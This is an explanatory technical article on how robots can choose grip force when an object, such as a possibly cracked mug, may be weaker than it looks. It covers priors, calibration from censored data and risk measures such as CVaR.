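# How Robots Should Scale Force When an Object May Be More Fragile Than It Looks

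## The problem: a force must be chosen before fragility is known

Robotic manipulation includes gripping, lifting, pushing and wiping, all of which work through contact force. A robot has to choose a force, or a motion that will produce one, before it touches the object. In a factory this is rarely difficult, because an engineer can look up how much each part weighs and how much force it can withstand. Homes, hospitals and warehouses are full of objects nobody has measured, and some of them are weaker than they look. Pavlic, Geier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Control Architecture for Safe Grasping of Fragile Objects* that most existing grasp controllers nevertheless assume prior knowledge of the object.

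A robot must lift a 0.3 kg ceramic mug from a kitchen counter by pinching its wall between two rubber-tipped fingers. An earlier knock may have left a hairline crack that no camera can detect. The robot must grip the mug firmly enough to keep it from falling and breaking, but gently enough not to break it if it is cracked.

The needed force is the smallest force that does the task, which here is holding the mug without letting it slip. The damage threshold is the smallest force that causes lasting harm to the object at a given contact point and in a given direction. The safe force range lies between the two and can be empty.

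### What the task needs

The needed force follows from a short calculation. Each finger presses on the wall with a force F. Friction at each finger can then carry an upward load of at most μF, where μ is the coefficient of friction between fingertip and mug. The two fingers share the weight mg, so the mug stays put only if 2μF ≥ mg, which gives

F ≥ mg / (2μ).

*Assessment of Hand Function Through the Coordination of Contact Forces* gives the same model for the human hand, where the minimum grip equals the load on the finger divided by the coefficient of friction. With m = 0.3 kg and μ = 0.5, the minimum grip is about 2.9 newtons (N) per finger.

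The required force changes during the task. Adding 0.25 kg of tea raises it to 5.4 N. Accelerating the full mug upward at 2 m/s² raises it to 6.5 N, because the fingers must support m(g + a) instead of mg. A wet glaze that halves the friction coefficient doubles each of these forces.

A robot can track such changes by touch. In *Multimodal tactile sensing fused with vision for dexterous robotic housekeeping*, a robot hand held a 6.8 g paper cup while added water raised its weight to about 100 g. Tactile sensors on the fingers detected slip as the cup grew heavier, and the hand tightened until the slip stopped, without deforming the cup. Slip is a good signal because a small slip does no harm and the robot can correct it.

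Suppose, for illustration, that the wall of a sound mug can bear 200 N between the fingertips and that a crack lowers this damage threshold to 6 N. When the cracked mug is empty, the safe force range is about 3 N to 6 N, which a careful gripper can hit. With tea in it, the range shrinks to between 5.4 N and 6 N. If the robot accelerates the full mug upward at 2 m/s², no grip at those two points can hold the mug without damaging it. The robot then has to move more slowly, support the mug from below, or leave it where it is.

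### Stiff is not the same as strong

How much an object gives under a light squeeze indicates its stiffness (force per unit of displacement), but not how fragile it is. Fragility depends on strength, the load a material or object bears before it yields or breaks.

Eggshell is the standard example of a stiff object that breaks easily. *ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a simulated test of whether robots damage what they grip, models it with an elastic modulus (the stiffness of the material itself) of 30 GPa and a tensile strength of 19.9 MPa. Dividing the strength by the modulus shows that the shell breaks when stretched by about 0.07%, far too little to notice. The benchmark gives cherry tomato skin a modulus of 18.1 MPa and a strength of 2.06 MPa. The skin is over a thousand times less stiff than eggshell but only about ten times weaker, and it would stretch by about 11%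 before tearing if stress stayed proportional to stretch until then.

A wine glass, like an egg, is stiff but weak. Rubber is thousands of times softer than eggshell but can stretch to several times its length without harm. A robot that assumes stiffer objects can withstand more force will therefore be too gentle with rubber balls and too rough with glasses. The cracked mug is even harder to judge, because a short crack may hardly change the wall's stiffness while removing most of its strength.

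### How objects fail, and what warns of it

Mugs, glasses and eggs fail by brittle fracture. Where tensile stress exceeds the material's strength, small cracks open and spread, and the object breaks suddenly. *Mechanical Design Principles of Avian Eggshells for Survivability* (Liu, Jiang and Wang, 2022) reports compression tests on half eggshells. Shells without their inner membrane could carry almost no load once they broke. Shells with the membrane broke at nearly the same force but still carried part of the load. A robot that waits for the force reading to drop will stop only after a brittle object has broken.

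Soft tissue is more forgiving. When a finger presses into a strawberry or a boiled potato, cells crush under the contact while the object as a whole keeps its shape. The object softens as it is pressed, so each further millimetre adds less force than the last. This softening can be measured and comes before serious damage, so it serves as a warning. But bruising starts gradually, so somebody has to decide how much of it counts as harm. Park and colleagues deliberately set their criteria for soft tissue to tolerate limited local damage.

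A thin wall, such as the side of a paper cup, resists up to a point and then buckles inward, after which it resists less than before. The buckling can be seen and measured, but a controller that holds force constant will respond to the weaker resistance by closing further and finish crushing the cup, while one that holds the gripper opening constant will not.

The quantity to limit depends on how the object fails. *Modeling of a Soft-Rigid Gripper Actuated by a Linear-Extension Soft Pneumatic Actuator* capped force at 2 N for a light bulb and a raw egg, and fingertip displacement at 3 mm for bread and cake. These "safe" values came from a trial to find the least force and displacement that would lift the objects stably. The 2 N is therefore the force needed for lifting, and the trial doesn't show how much more force would have broken the egg.

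### One object has many thresholds

The force that damages an object depends on how the object is contacted, so a single threshold for "the mug" or "the egg" can be badly misleading. In Liu and colleagues' tests, a half eggshell broke at 49.0 N when pressed from outside and at 2.6 N when pressed from inside. Changing only the direction of the force lowered the threshold by a factor of nearly nineteen.

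Their explanation is directly relevant to hidden cracks. Pressing the dome from outside opens a tiny crack on the inner surface, directly under the load, well before the shell fails. That crack stops when it grows into a region where the shell is under compression. The shell fails only when a second crack opens on the outer surface, a little way from the loading point, and spreads. To check this, Liu and colleagues drilled small holes in some shells. A hole near where this second crack starts greatly lowered the breaking force, while a hole directly under the load did not change it.

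Something similar presumably holds for the mug, although its shape and material differ. The same hairline crack could be harmless when the fingers grip in one place but break the mug when they grip a centimetre away. Park and colleagues found that the damage threshold of a plastic portion cup also depends strongly on where the gripper holds it.

Contact area matters because material fails under stress, which is force divided by area. A force of three newtons produces a pressure of 30 kPa over a square centimetre and 3 MPa over a square millimetre. *Latent Diffeomorphic Co-Design of End-Effectors for Deformable and Fragile Object Manipulation* (Ikemura, Dong and Pokorny, 2026) optimises the shape of robot fingers for handling jelly and fish fillets, and scores each design on both the mean stress in the object and the highest stress at a few points. A grip with a low mean stress can still tear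 the jelly at an edge.

The force that damages an object can also depend on how fast it is applied. Wet tissue resists a fast squeeze differently from a slow one because the fluid inside it needs time to move, so a published failure force for a strawberry holds only for the speed at which the laboratory pressed the fruit. Park and colleagues therefore record the test conditions beside each failure force.

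Past loads are the hardest factor for a robot to account for. The small inner crack in the eggshell appears at a load the shell survives, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which routine visual inspection could not detect such cracks. An object can look undamaged after a squeeze and still be weaker at some other contact later. Yesterday's successful lift is evidence that the mug is sound, but not proof, and the lift itself may have changed the mug.

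### Where in the robot the force is decided

Most manipulation robots use layers of control. The top layer is a policy, a program that turns observations into actions, typically a few to a few tens of times a second. The policy is increasingly a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network that turns images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the shelf" into robot actions. A lower-level controller turns those actions into motor commands, often around a thousand times a second. Some controllers also use impedance control, which makes the arm respond to contact like a chosen mass, spring and damper.

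Both layers use sensor readings. In *Tactile Robotics*, Luo, Lepora and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of sensor. Force/torque sensors give one value per axis at a single point, such as the wrist or fingertip, while tactile sensors give a spatial distribution of contact readings. Only the distribution can show directly that a force is concentrated on an edge. Many grippers have neither kind of sensor.

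In a typical setup, the policy sends a target opening rather than a force, and the gripper's position controller drives the fingers towards that opening. When the mug stops the fingers short of the target, the controller applies a force that increases with the remaining gap. A command to close fully therefore makes the gripper squeeze the mug as hard as its settings allow.

The policy can choose the force limit in advance, but a faster control layer has to enforce it because the force can rise too far between the policy's decisions. Suppose a finger closes at 50 mm/s on a contact with a stiffness of 10 N/mm. If the policy acts every 100 ms, the finger would advance 5 mm between decisions and the force would reach 50 N. A controller that checks every millisecond can react after 0.05 mm, when the force is 0.5 N.

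Pavlic and colleagues fitted force/torque sensors, read 1,000 times a second, to the fingertips of a commercial position-controlled gripper. As the arm lifts, the sideways load on the fingertips grows, and the controller raises the desired grip force in proportion, using fixed gains and no estimate of mass or friction. The gains in effect act as an assumed friction coefficient, so a slippery enough object should still slip. The researchers set the upper limit on grip force to avoid overloading the sensor and the motors. The design estimates the force needed to hold the object during the lift, but not the force that would damage it.

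### Fragility ignored, inferred or felt

A robot can apply too much force for quite different reasons, and each calls for its own remedy.

Sometimes an object's fragility is visible, but the policy doesn't use that information. Park and colleagues include an object in their library only if it is recognisable in images and its appearance gives cues to how it should be gripped. They examined the gripper commands of public VLA models and found that the commands cluster near fully open and fully closed, with much the same distribution for an egg, a cherry tomato and a walnut. The likely cause is the training data, which often label the gripper only as open or closed. Different training might fix this, but a better camera would not.

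In other cases the object shows no sign of damage, but its context suggests it may be fragile. The mug may be in a box marked for disposal or beside a chipped saucer, or its owner may have mentioned that it fell last week. These clues don't reveal a crack, but they make one more likely, so a robot that reasons from context can lower its force accordingly.

The remaining case is fragility that only contact can reveal. If one of two mugs from the same set is cracked, and the robot cannot tell which from the image or the room, it can only choose its first force based on how common cracks are, then learn from the first touch. Hidden fragility, in the strict sense, is a low damage threshold that observations before contact do not reveal. An egg does not count, because the robot can recognize its fragility before touching it, so a policy could handle every egg in the benchmark perfectly and still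 crush the cracked mug.

### How people set their grip

People face the same problem, and researchers have measured the margin between the grip force a person uses and the force at which the object would slip. *Control of Precision Grip Force in Lifting and Holding of Low-Mass Objects* (Hiramatsu, Kimura and colleagues, 2015) puts this margin at generally 20 to 50% of the grip force used by healthy adults. For the mug, that would mean a grip of 3.7 to 5.9 N, just inside the safe range of the cracked example. For the full mug, the same margin would mean 6.7 to 10.8 N, and the cracked wall would fail. In the paper's own experiment, 17 people held objects of 6 to 200 g, and the margin was a larger share of the grip force for the lightest objects, perhaps because lighter contact gives the fingers less sensory information.

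Part of the margin seems to make up for missing information. Willemet, Roël and colleagues (2024), in *Grip force control under sudden change of friction*, had 20 people lift a 293 g object, almost the weight of the mug, with glass sides whose friction the experimenters could change by ultrasonic vibration. Eleven people adjusted their grip to the friction before the object left the table, based on contact forces that Willemet and colleagues estimate at 0.13 N or less. They used 2.6 N on average to lift it. Another eight did not adjust beforehand and used 3.4 N, enough for either surface. Participants tightened their grip when friction fell during the hold, but did not loosen it when friction rose.

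People grip with a larger safety margin when they move an object. In *Open-Source Instrumented Object to Study Dexterous Object Manipulation*, participants who moved an object back and forth gripped it with an average of 4.61 N more than the slip force, with a standard deviation of 2.58 N between people. Their grip often began at 10 to 12 N and fell to about 8 N within a trial, through adjustment or fatigue.

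These experiments used measuring devices as objects and treated slip as the failure, so they provide little evidence about the upper edge. *The Visual Perception of Material Properties Affects Motor Planning in Prehension* (Ingvarsdóttir and Balkenius, 2020) studied 14 people lifting thin paper cups, which dent and spill if gripped too firmly. Participants reached more slowly for cups that needed careful handling and gripped them closer to the centre of mass. At first, whether a cup looked matt or glossy influenced the reach, but after a series of lifts the weight they had felt mattered most. The study recorded movement, not grip force, so it does not show how much people loosen their grip on something they know to be fragile. It does suggest that people take care by moving more slowly and choosing where to grip, and a robot could do both.

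Copying the human margin would be a mistake for a robot without a human sense of touch. In *Do Robots Really Need Anthropomorphic Hands?*, Fabisch, Zai El Amri and colleagues (2025) note that even people's anticipatory control of grasping becomes outdated without tactile feedback. A robot with poor sensors needs a wider margin against slipping, but the cracked mug cannot withstand the extra force.

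### The task as a decision under uncertainty

Decision theorists typically model such problems as a partially observed Markov decision process. The world has a state that the robot can observe only in part, and each action changes the state and brings a new observation. For the mug, the state includes quantities the robot can measure (positions, speeds, contact forces), quantities it cannot (mass, friction, and the damage threshold F_dmg at every contact point p and direction n), and a marker D that is 0 until the mug is damaged and 1 afterward.

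The marker D becomes 1 as soon as the applied force f exceeds F_dmg(p, n) or the mug falls and breaks, and it stays 1 from then on. Because past loads can weaken an object, F_dmg may decrease during the task. The robot chooses its actions based on a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden part of the state given everything observed so far. A reasonable aim is to maximise the probability that the task ends complete with D = 0. The safe success rate measures this over many trials as the share in which the task is completed and nothing is damaged.

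In most control problems, the controller measures an error and corrects it, but D is permanent. A contact at 4 N that does no harm shows only that the threshold at that point was above 4 N. The robot would have to break the mug to find the exact threshold. Trial and error therefore has to start at a low force and increase it in small steps, each of which could break the mug.

Always choosing the smallest force does not solve the problem either, because friction is also uncertain and the robot will drop the mug if a 3 N grip proves too weak. Refusing to lift keeps D at 0 but fails the task. This is sometimes the right choice, but it would be absurd as a general policy. How much force is reasonable depends on how likely a crack is and how much it would weaken the wall. At first touch, the robot has no tactile evidence of either, only its prior belief.

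## Forming a belief about fragility before contact

A robot's prior for a grasp (its belief before contact) has to cover at least four quantities: mass, friction, the damage threshold, and stiffness, which determines how fast the force rises as the fingers close. The robot can form this prior from tables of material data, a language model's general knowledge, the object's surroundings, and records of earlier grasps.

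### Recognising the material and looking it up

The simplest approach is to recognise an object's material and look up its properties. Paul, Wu and colleagues (2026) labelled training data this way in *PhysVGGT*. A program divided photographs of household products into parts. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, then assigned each part one of 12 materials and a hardness range. The researchers took density and friction from an engineering table and used an empirical formula to convert hardness into elastic modulus. They then trained a network on about 8,200 labelled objects. It predicts all these properties from one photograph in 0.13 seconds.

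On 13 real scenes unlike the training data, the network's friction coefficients were off by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4V, an older model. With an error of 0.10, the network would estimate the mug's coefficient as 0.4 or 0.6 instead of the true 0.5. The estimated force needed would then be 3.7 N or 2.5 N instead of 2.9 N, and the mug would slip at 2.5 N.

Friction also depends on both surfaces, so a table that lists it by object material doesn't account for the fingertip's surface. In *ViTacPhys*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the friction between each object and the fingertip material by placing the object on a plane coated in silicone to match their tactile sensors, then tilting the plane until the object slid.

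Strength data need even more care. Park and colleagues label every parameter in their object library as reported directly, fitted to a published test, or borrowed from a similar material. But even a well-documented strength value describes intact ceramic. A robot can use it to estimate roughly how much force a sound mug can bear, but not how much a mug with a hairline crack can.

### DeliGrasp: asking a language model

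A language model can estimate the physical properties of almost any object someone can describe, including objects missing from the tables. *DeliGrasp* (Xie, Valentini and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that turns such estimates into a grip. The system sends GPT-4 a short description, such as "empty paper cup", and a verb, usually "pick". One prompt asks for the object's mass m, friction coefficient μ and spring constant k, and a second asks for a gripper program based on those values.

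The program opens the fingers to the object's width, measured by a depth camera, and closes them in small steps Δx. At each step it raises the output force by 0.1 × kΔx. It stops when the measured contact force reaches mg/μ, the total that the two fingers must supply. The guessed stiffness k therefore determines how quickly the force increases, and the guessed mass m and friction coefficient μ determine the force at which the program stops.

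Xie and colleagues tested DeliGrasp on 12 objects, from a 0.8 g paper airplane to a 900 g bag of rice, with ten attempts each. An attempt failed if the object slipped or was damaged in a way they had specified for it, such as a crumpled cup or a torn raspberry. DeliGrasp succeeded in 80% of attempts. Closing with full force succeeded in 28%, and closing to the object's visible width in 29%. Controllers that tightened in response to slip succeeded in 51% or 55%, depending on their starting force. When GPT-4 chose the force settings directly, without first estimating mass and friction, success fell to 70%.

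The estimates behind this result were poor. GPT-4 overestimated mass by a factor of 2.5 on average, and its spring constants were off by a factor of 6.5. The target force was too high by a factor of only about two, because GPT-4 also assumed more friction than the researchers did, which partly cancelled the error in mass.

Of the 24 failed attempts, only three damaged the object, and ten involved the bag of rice, which the researchers estimated needed more force than the gripper could produce. This pattern fits a system that targets the needed force and never estimates the damage threshold. DeliGrasp protects a raspberry by squeezing no harder than its weight seems to require. If the target were about twice the force needed, the gripper would apply 5.7 N per finger to the empty mug, just below the 6 N at which the cracked wall failed in the earlier example, and 10.5 N to the full mug, which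 would break the wall.

### How accurate newer estimates are

Mass estimates have since improved. In *PhysQuantAgent*, Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) filmed about 300 everyday objects with a median mass of 80 g and asked models to estimate their masses. They scored each answer by dividing the smaller of the estimated and true masses by the larger, so a perfect answer scores 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.72. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.78, or 0.81 when the researchers marked the object in the image with a box. An estimate of about 235 g or 385 g for the 300 g mug would score 0.78.

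Some remaining errors particularly affect fragile objects. Yokomizo and colleagues also gave the models size measurements from a laser depth sensor, but its pulses can pass through glass and distort the measurements. They tried computer-generated cross-sections too, which sometimes showed parts that did not exist.

In the ViTacPhys experiments, text descriptions gave useful but incomplete information about objects' physical properties. GPT-5.4 described each object from five video frames taken before contact and suggested its likely properties. From this text alone, a trained predictor put 54% of test cases in the right one of three mass classes and 74% in the right friction class, with an average stiffness error of 25%. Adding video and touch raised mass accuracy to 88% and friction accuracy to 98%, and cut the stiffness error to 9%. The text still helped once contact had begun, since removing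 it lowered mass accuracy to 81%, though friction accuracy hardly changed. Liu and colleagues treat the text as a prior in the formal sense, to be combined with evidence from the grasp.

A usable prior also has to represent the robot's uncertainty. *PhysVista* (Peng, Lu et al., 2026) includes questions whose correct answer is that the video doesn't show enough to determine a quantity such as friction, or the outcome of an event. GPT-5.2 got 76% of these uncertainty questions right. The newer GPT-6 Sol got 60%, although it beat GPT-5.2 by 63% to 50% on reasoning about physical events. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57%, up from 47% for Opus 4.6. A stronger model is therefore not reliably better at recognising when a video lacks the information needed to answer. Robot builders would do better to set the width of the prior from measured errors than from the model's stated confidence.

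These systems estimate the quantities that determine the needed force, plus stiffness or hardness. None of them outputs a damage threshold, and neither stiffness nor hardness can substitute for strength.

### Evidence from context

A robot can use an object's surroundings to infer properties that its surface doesn't show. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *PhysCaP* that vision-language models substantially overestimated the mass of an empty drink can, presumably because it looks like a full one. In one task, a robot had to find the only empty can among four, two of them sealed and two open with straws in them. A planner that considered that sealed cans are rarely empty needed to handle two cans on average, while a version without this reasoning handled all four.

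The same logic applies to cracks. Suppose that 5% of all mugs are cracked, and that a cracked mug is ten times as likely as a sound one to end up in a box marked for disposal. The odds that a mug in that box is cracked are then 50 to 95 instead of 5 to 95, a probability of about 34%. The factor of ten is invented, and a real robot would need data to estimate it.

The wording of an object's description also provides context, but models don't always use it. GPT-4 estimated a mass of 10 g for the "empty paper cup" and 250 g for the "paper cup filled with water". Yet in the basic version of DeliGrasp, it estimated 200 g for both an ordinary avocado and a "larger" one that weighed 306 g, and the robot lifted the larger one in only 20% of attempts. Another version, which had additional training and a prompt that made the model compare the object with lighter and heavier ones, estimated 300 g and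 lifted it every time.

An owner can also state a limit. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, give the example of a 5 N force limit on a cable, which software can convert into a constraint for the controller to enforce. They caution that current models still misinterpret limits on force, region and tolerance, so a stated number should reach the controller without a model rounding or reinterpreting it.

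### Records of earlier grasps and breakages

Past grasps with the same gripper are probably the most useful source for estimating how much force an object needs. In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the smallest total force that lifted each of 129 objects. For a new object, their system finds the six or seven most similar records and gives them, with an image of the object, to a vision-language model, which estimates the force. The average error of these estimates fell from 1.1–1.9 N without records to 0.43–0.56 N with them, depending on the model.

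The records helped because they showed how this gripper behaves. Without them, the models typically estimated a friction coefficient of about 0.6 and applied the textbook formula. The soft fingers bent around objects and held them much better than this calculation implied. For an opened box of crackers, a model without records output 5.5 N, 2.75 times the needed force, and the gripper crushed the box. For a champagne glass that needed 1 N, the estimates ranged from 3.6 to 7 N.

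A single image cannot distinguish a full opaque bottle from an empty one. The 129 records include only the force that lifted each object, not the force needed to break it. A robot builder could record breakages in the same way, with the contact point, the force and anything known about the object's history. Several broken mugs from one dishwasher rack would be good evidence about the next mug in the rack. Such records would accumulate slowly because breakages are rare.

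### Why one best estimate fails

Mugs don't vary smoothly around a typical strength. Most are sound and a few are cracked, so a prior over the damage threshold needs a component for each. In the running example, 95% of mugs are sound and break only above 200 N. The other 5% are cracked, with thresholds spread evenly between 2 and 12 N. The mug that failed at 6 N earlier is one case from that range. The chance that a grip of f newtons breaks the mug is then

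P(break) = 0.05 × (f − 2) / 10, for f between 2 and 12 N.

The chance that the mug fails is about 0.45% at 2.9 N, the force needed when it is empty, and 1.7% at 5.4 N, the force needed when it has tea in it. The chance stays at 5% from 12 N to 200 N because every cracked mug has already failed and no sound one has.

A single best estimate of the breaking threshold leaves out the chance that the mug is cracked. The most likely value and the median are both above 200 N. If, for simplicity, every sound mug breaks at exactly 200 N, the average threshold is about 190 N. Adding an error bar doesn't help much. A bell curve with the same mean and spread has a standard deviation of 42 N, and its fifth percentile, which looks like a cautious choice, is about 121 N, enough to break every cracked mug. The same curve puts the chance of a threshold below 12 N at about 1 in 90,000, when it is really 1 in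 20.

The robot needs estimates of how common cracked mugs are and how weak they get. A more accurate estimate of the typical mug's strength would not provide these, and neither will a language model if the question asks only how much force a mug can bear.

### Making the prior conservative

A robot can make its prior more conservative by giving weak objects more weight than the data support. Raising the assumed share of cracked objects from 5% to 10% doubles the predicted chance of breakage at every force up to 200 N. This guards against undercounting cracked objects, which is likely when visual inspection cannot detect the cracks.

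A robot can also leave the distribution as it is and plan around a low quantile, a force that would break only a small share of mugs. With the running example's prior, the 1% quantile is 4 N and the 2% quantile is 6 N. The chosen percentage must be well below the share of mugs that are cracked. The 5% quantile is 12 N but the 6% quantile is above 200 N, so slightly misjudging how common cracks are could change the answer greatly.

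When nobody knows what share of mugs are cracked, the robot can keep a set of plausible priors and judge each force by the prior that gives the highest chance of breakage. Suppose the share could be anything from 2% to 15%, and cracked mugs might break at forces spread over either 2 to 12 N or 2 to 7 N. The chance of breaking the mug at 5.4 N then ranges from 0.7% to 10%, and the robot plans for 10%. This method makes the ignorance explicit, but choosing the set is difficult. If the set includes a prior under which most mugs break at 1 N, no grip will look acceptable.

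How cautious the robot should be depends on how bad breaking the object would be compared with failing the task. That comparison is part of choosing a force limit.

### Checking calibration when little breaks

A prior is calibrated if breakages happen as often as it predicts. To check this, the robot can add up the predicted chances of breakage over many lifts and compare the total with the number of objects that broke. If 1,000 different mugs each had a predicted chance of 0.5%, about five should break, and anything from one to ten would be unsurprising. A check on 1,000 mugs can detect a prior that is off by a factor of four, but not one that is off by a third.

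Smaller samples provide very little evidence. A robot that lifts 100 different mugs at 5.4 N has an 18% chance of breaking none, even if the running example's prior is right. To show with 95% confidence that a 3 N grip breaks no more than 0.5% of mugs, the robot would have to lift about 600 different mugs without breaking any. Lifting one mug 600 times would not count, because that tests only one mug's breaking threshold. Some mugs that seem intact may also have unnoticed internal damage.

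Statisticians call such data censored, because survival gives only a lower bound on the threshold. The standard way to use them starts with F(f), the prior's probability that the threshold is at most f. Each mug that survives force f contributes a factor 1 − F(f), and each mug that breaks contributes F(f). The product of these factors is the probability of the whole record under that prior, so different priors can be compared fairly. Treating the survived force as the threshold would make sound mugs look far too weak, and averaging only the forces at which mugs broke would leave the sound ones out.

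No statistical method can determine from a robot's records how often objects break at forces it has never tried. If the robot always grips at 3 N, its records fit the running example's prior exactly as well as one in which 0.5% of mugs break below 3 N and all the others withstand 200 N. Yet a 10 N grip is much riskier under the running example's prior.

*Learning Thresholds with Latent Values and Censored Feedback* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analyses a general version of this problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses a level and earns a reward only if the level does not exceed a hidden value, which it never sees. The paper's applications are auctions, crowdsourcing and hiring, but a grip that must stay below an unseen damage threshold has a similar form. To come within ε of the best possible average reward, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε³ attempts, so halving ε takes about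 eight times as many. This result requires either the rewards or the distribution of hidden values to be somewhat smooth. If the hidden values can cluster at a single point and the reward can jump there, no finite number of attempts is enough. A batch of mugs with the same manufacturing flaw could produce such a cluster.

Breaking objects deliberately in a laboratory is better than waiting for them to break in people's kitchens. Researchers can measure how weak cracked mugs are by pressing discarded ones at several contact points until they fail. Because discarded mugs are not a fair sample of those in use, estimating how common cracks are requires a separate inspection of ordinary mugs, with a method that can find hidden cracks.

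### The cost of blanket pessimism

Even though calibration is hard, the robot should not assume that every object is fragile. If it assumed that any mug might break at 2 N, it could never lift one, because even an empty mug needs 2.9 N. It would refuse the 95 sound mugs in every 100, along with some cracked ones it could have lifted safely.

Milder pessimism about fragility leads to weaker grips, and some of those fail. When Shang and colleagues tested their system on 30 new objects, the records cut the share of excessive forces from 34% to 1.3% but raised the share of insufficient ones from 3% to 11.3%. In their setup, a slip-correction program fixed every grasp that started too weak. A robot that cannot detect slip would have dropped some of those objects or failed to lift them.

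Being pessimistic about each quantity separately can also make a safe grip seem impossible when it isn't. A mass of 385 g and a friction coefficient of 0.4 are both within the typical errors of image-based estimates, and together they put the needed force at 4.7 N. If the damage threshold is set at the 1% quantile of 4 N, no force appears both strong enough and safe. The actual mug, however, weighs 300 g, has a friction coefficient of 0.5 and needs only 2.9 N. A robot that combines the full distributions avoids much of this problem, because a mug is unlikely to be heavy, slippery and cracked all at once.

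An operator whose robot keeps refusing ordinary mugs, or takes a minute over each, will probably raise the force limit or disable it. The robot would then grip cracked mugs as hard as sound ones.

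## Turning the belief into a force limit

The prior gives the chance that the mug will break at each force. To set a force limit (the largest force it may apply given its current belief), the robot also needs a rule for weighing a broken mug against a failed lift.

The calculations below keep the running example's prior, under which a grip of x newtons breaks the mug with probability F(x) = 0.005(x − 2) for x between 2 and 12. So far, the robot has known how much grip force it needs to lift the mug. Now suppose it cannot tell how full or slippery the mug is, and the needed force is equally likely to be anything from 2 to 6 N, whether or not the mug is cracked. If the grip is too weak, the mug slips during a small trial lift and lands unharmed.

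### Four decision rules

The simplest rule picks the force with the least expected cost. If a breakage costs B and a failed grip costs C, a fixed force x between 2 and 6 N has an expected cost of

B × F(x) + C × (6 − x)/4.

Each extra newton adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of breakage and takes 25 points off the chance of a failed grip. Using less than 6 N is therefore better only if a breakage (B) is more than 50 times as bad as a failed grip (C). Above that ratio, the best force drops straight to 2 N, which never lifts the mug, so the robot might as well leave it alone. If a failed grip causes the owner 20 cents' worth of annoyance, the switch happens when the mug is worth $10. Without the trial lift, a weak grip could drop the mug from a height, so C would be nearly as large as B and 6 N would always be the better choice.

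Minimizing expected cost is a reasonable rule for a robot that handles many cheap objects and has a roughly accurate prior. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) accept this rule when the costs are known to have no long tail, but doubt that a passenger would be reassured to hear that a car doesn't crash on average.

A second rule caps the probability of breakage and uses the largest force under the cap, which means planning around a low quantile of the mug's breaking force. A 2% cap allows 6 N, which always holds the mug, while a 1% cap allows only 4 N, which holds it half the time. Majumdar and Pavone consider such caps suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and breakage is also a yes-or-no event. A cap also suits cases where someone other than the robot's builder, such as a hospital, decides how much breakage is tolerable. The cap must specify whether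 it applies to each mug or to a set of mugs, because a robot that takes a 1% risk with each of 100 different mugs has a 63% chance of breaking at least one.

A cap on breakage ignores how bad the bad outcomes are. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this problem with two controllers. One produces a loss of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. The other produces a loss of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. A rule based only on the loss exceeded at most 30% of the time, known as the value at risk, would choose the second controller because 1.99 is less than 2. A cap on breakage would likewise treat an empty mug over a sink the same as a mug of boiling tea over someone's lap.

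Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks at the whole tail. It is the average cost over the worst share α of outcomes:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(Z) du,

where Z is the cost and VaR_u(Z), the value at risk, is the smallest cost that Z exceeds with probability at most u. Some authors label the same measure by 1 − α, as *FIRMGrasp* (2026) does, so one paper's 95% level can be another's 5%.

With α = 5% and a grip of 6 N, the worst 5% of lifts are the 2% that break the mug and another 3% in which nothing goes wrong, so the CVaR is 0.4B. At 2 N every grip fails and the CVaR is C. No force in between has a lower CVaR than the better of these two, so the robot leaves the mug alone once a breakage costs more than 2.5 times as much as a failed grip, compared with 50 times under expected cost. The choice of α therefore matters as much as the cost assigned to a breakage, and a builder who picks 5%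 out of habit lowers the threshold for leaving the mug alone by a factor of 20.

CVaR is most useful when harm comes in degrees. If every breakage is equally bad and the robot counts nothing else, CVaR ranks forces as F(x) does until F(x) reaches α. Beyond that point, it rates all forces as equally bad. CVaR also offers some protection against a wrong prior. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that risk measures of this kind equal the expected cost under the worst distribution in some set. For CVaR at 5%, that set contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than 20 times as likely as the robot believes.

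Some grasp planners already use CVaR to guard against losing the object. *FIRMGrasp* applies CVaR to a quantity that depends on friction. *Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to a cost that combines contact stability, friction margins and slip. A planner for fragile objects would also need a damage term, because otherwise it could squeeze harder to prevent slipping.

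The last rule, planning for the worst case, fails for the mug just as blanket pessimism does. The mug needs 6 N but might break above 2 N, so no force is acceptable. Majumdar and Pavone compare this to keeping a car in the garage forever so that it never crashes. But they accept worst-case planning for low-level control, such as following a trajectory, where errors have known bounds. For example, if a gripper can overshoot its target force by at most 0.3 N, subtracting 0.3 N from the force limit is sensible.

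A rule that works for a single decision can also give inconsistent answers when the robot decides repeatedly. In an example from Majumdar and Pavone, a robot that calculates CVaR over a whole task rejects a plan at the start that it would accept one step later in every situation it could be in. Similarly, a robot that reassesses its grip as the force rises could refuse to grip a mug even though it would accept the grip at the next step whatever it learned. Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying the measure one step at a time and compounding the results, which removes the inconsistency but makes the final number harder to interpret.

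### A fixed force or a slow rise

These calculations assumed that the robot commits to one force. It could instead start at 2 N, increase the force slowly, and stop as soon as a slight upward pull shows that the grip holds. A cracked mug then breaks only if its threshold is below the force needed to hold it. That force averages 4 N, so the chance of breakage is 0.05 × (4 − 2)/10, or 1%.

That is half the breakage of a fixed 6 N grip, because the robot no longer applies 6 N to a mug that needs only 3 N. For the remaining 1% of mugs, the safe force range is empty, so no grip at those two contact points could hold them without breaking them. The robot can save these mugs only by giving up in time, which requires a warning sign, such as a crackle before the wall breaks. If a warning sign stops the robot in time for half of these mugs, 0.5% of all mugs break and another 0.5% stay on the counter.

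| Policy | Lifted undamaged | Broken | Left undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 6 N | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Fixed 4 N | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| Slow rise, stop when the mug holds | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| Slow rise with a warning sign | 99% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

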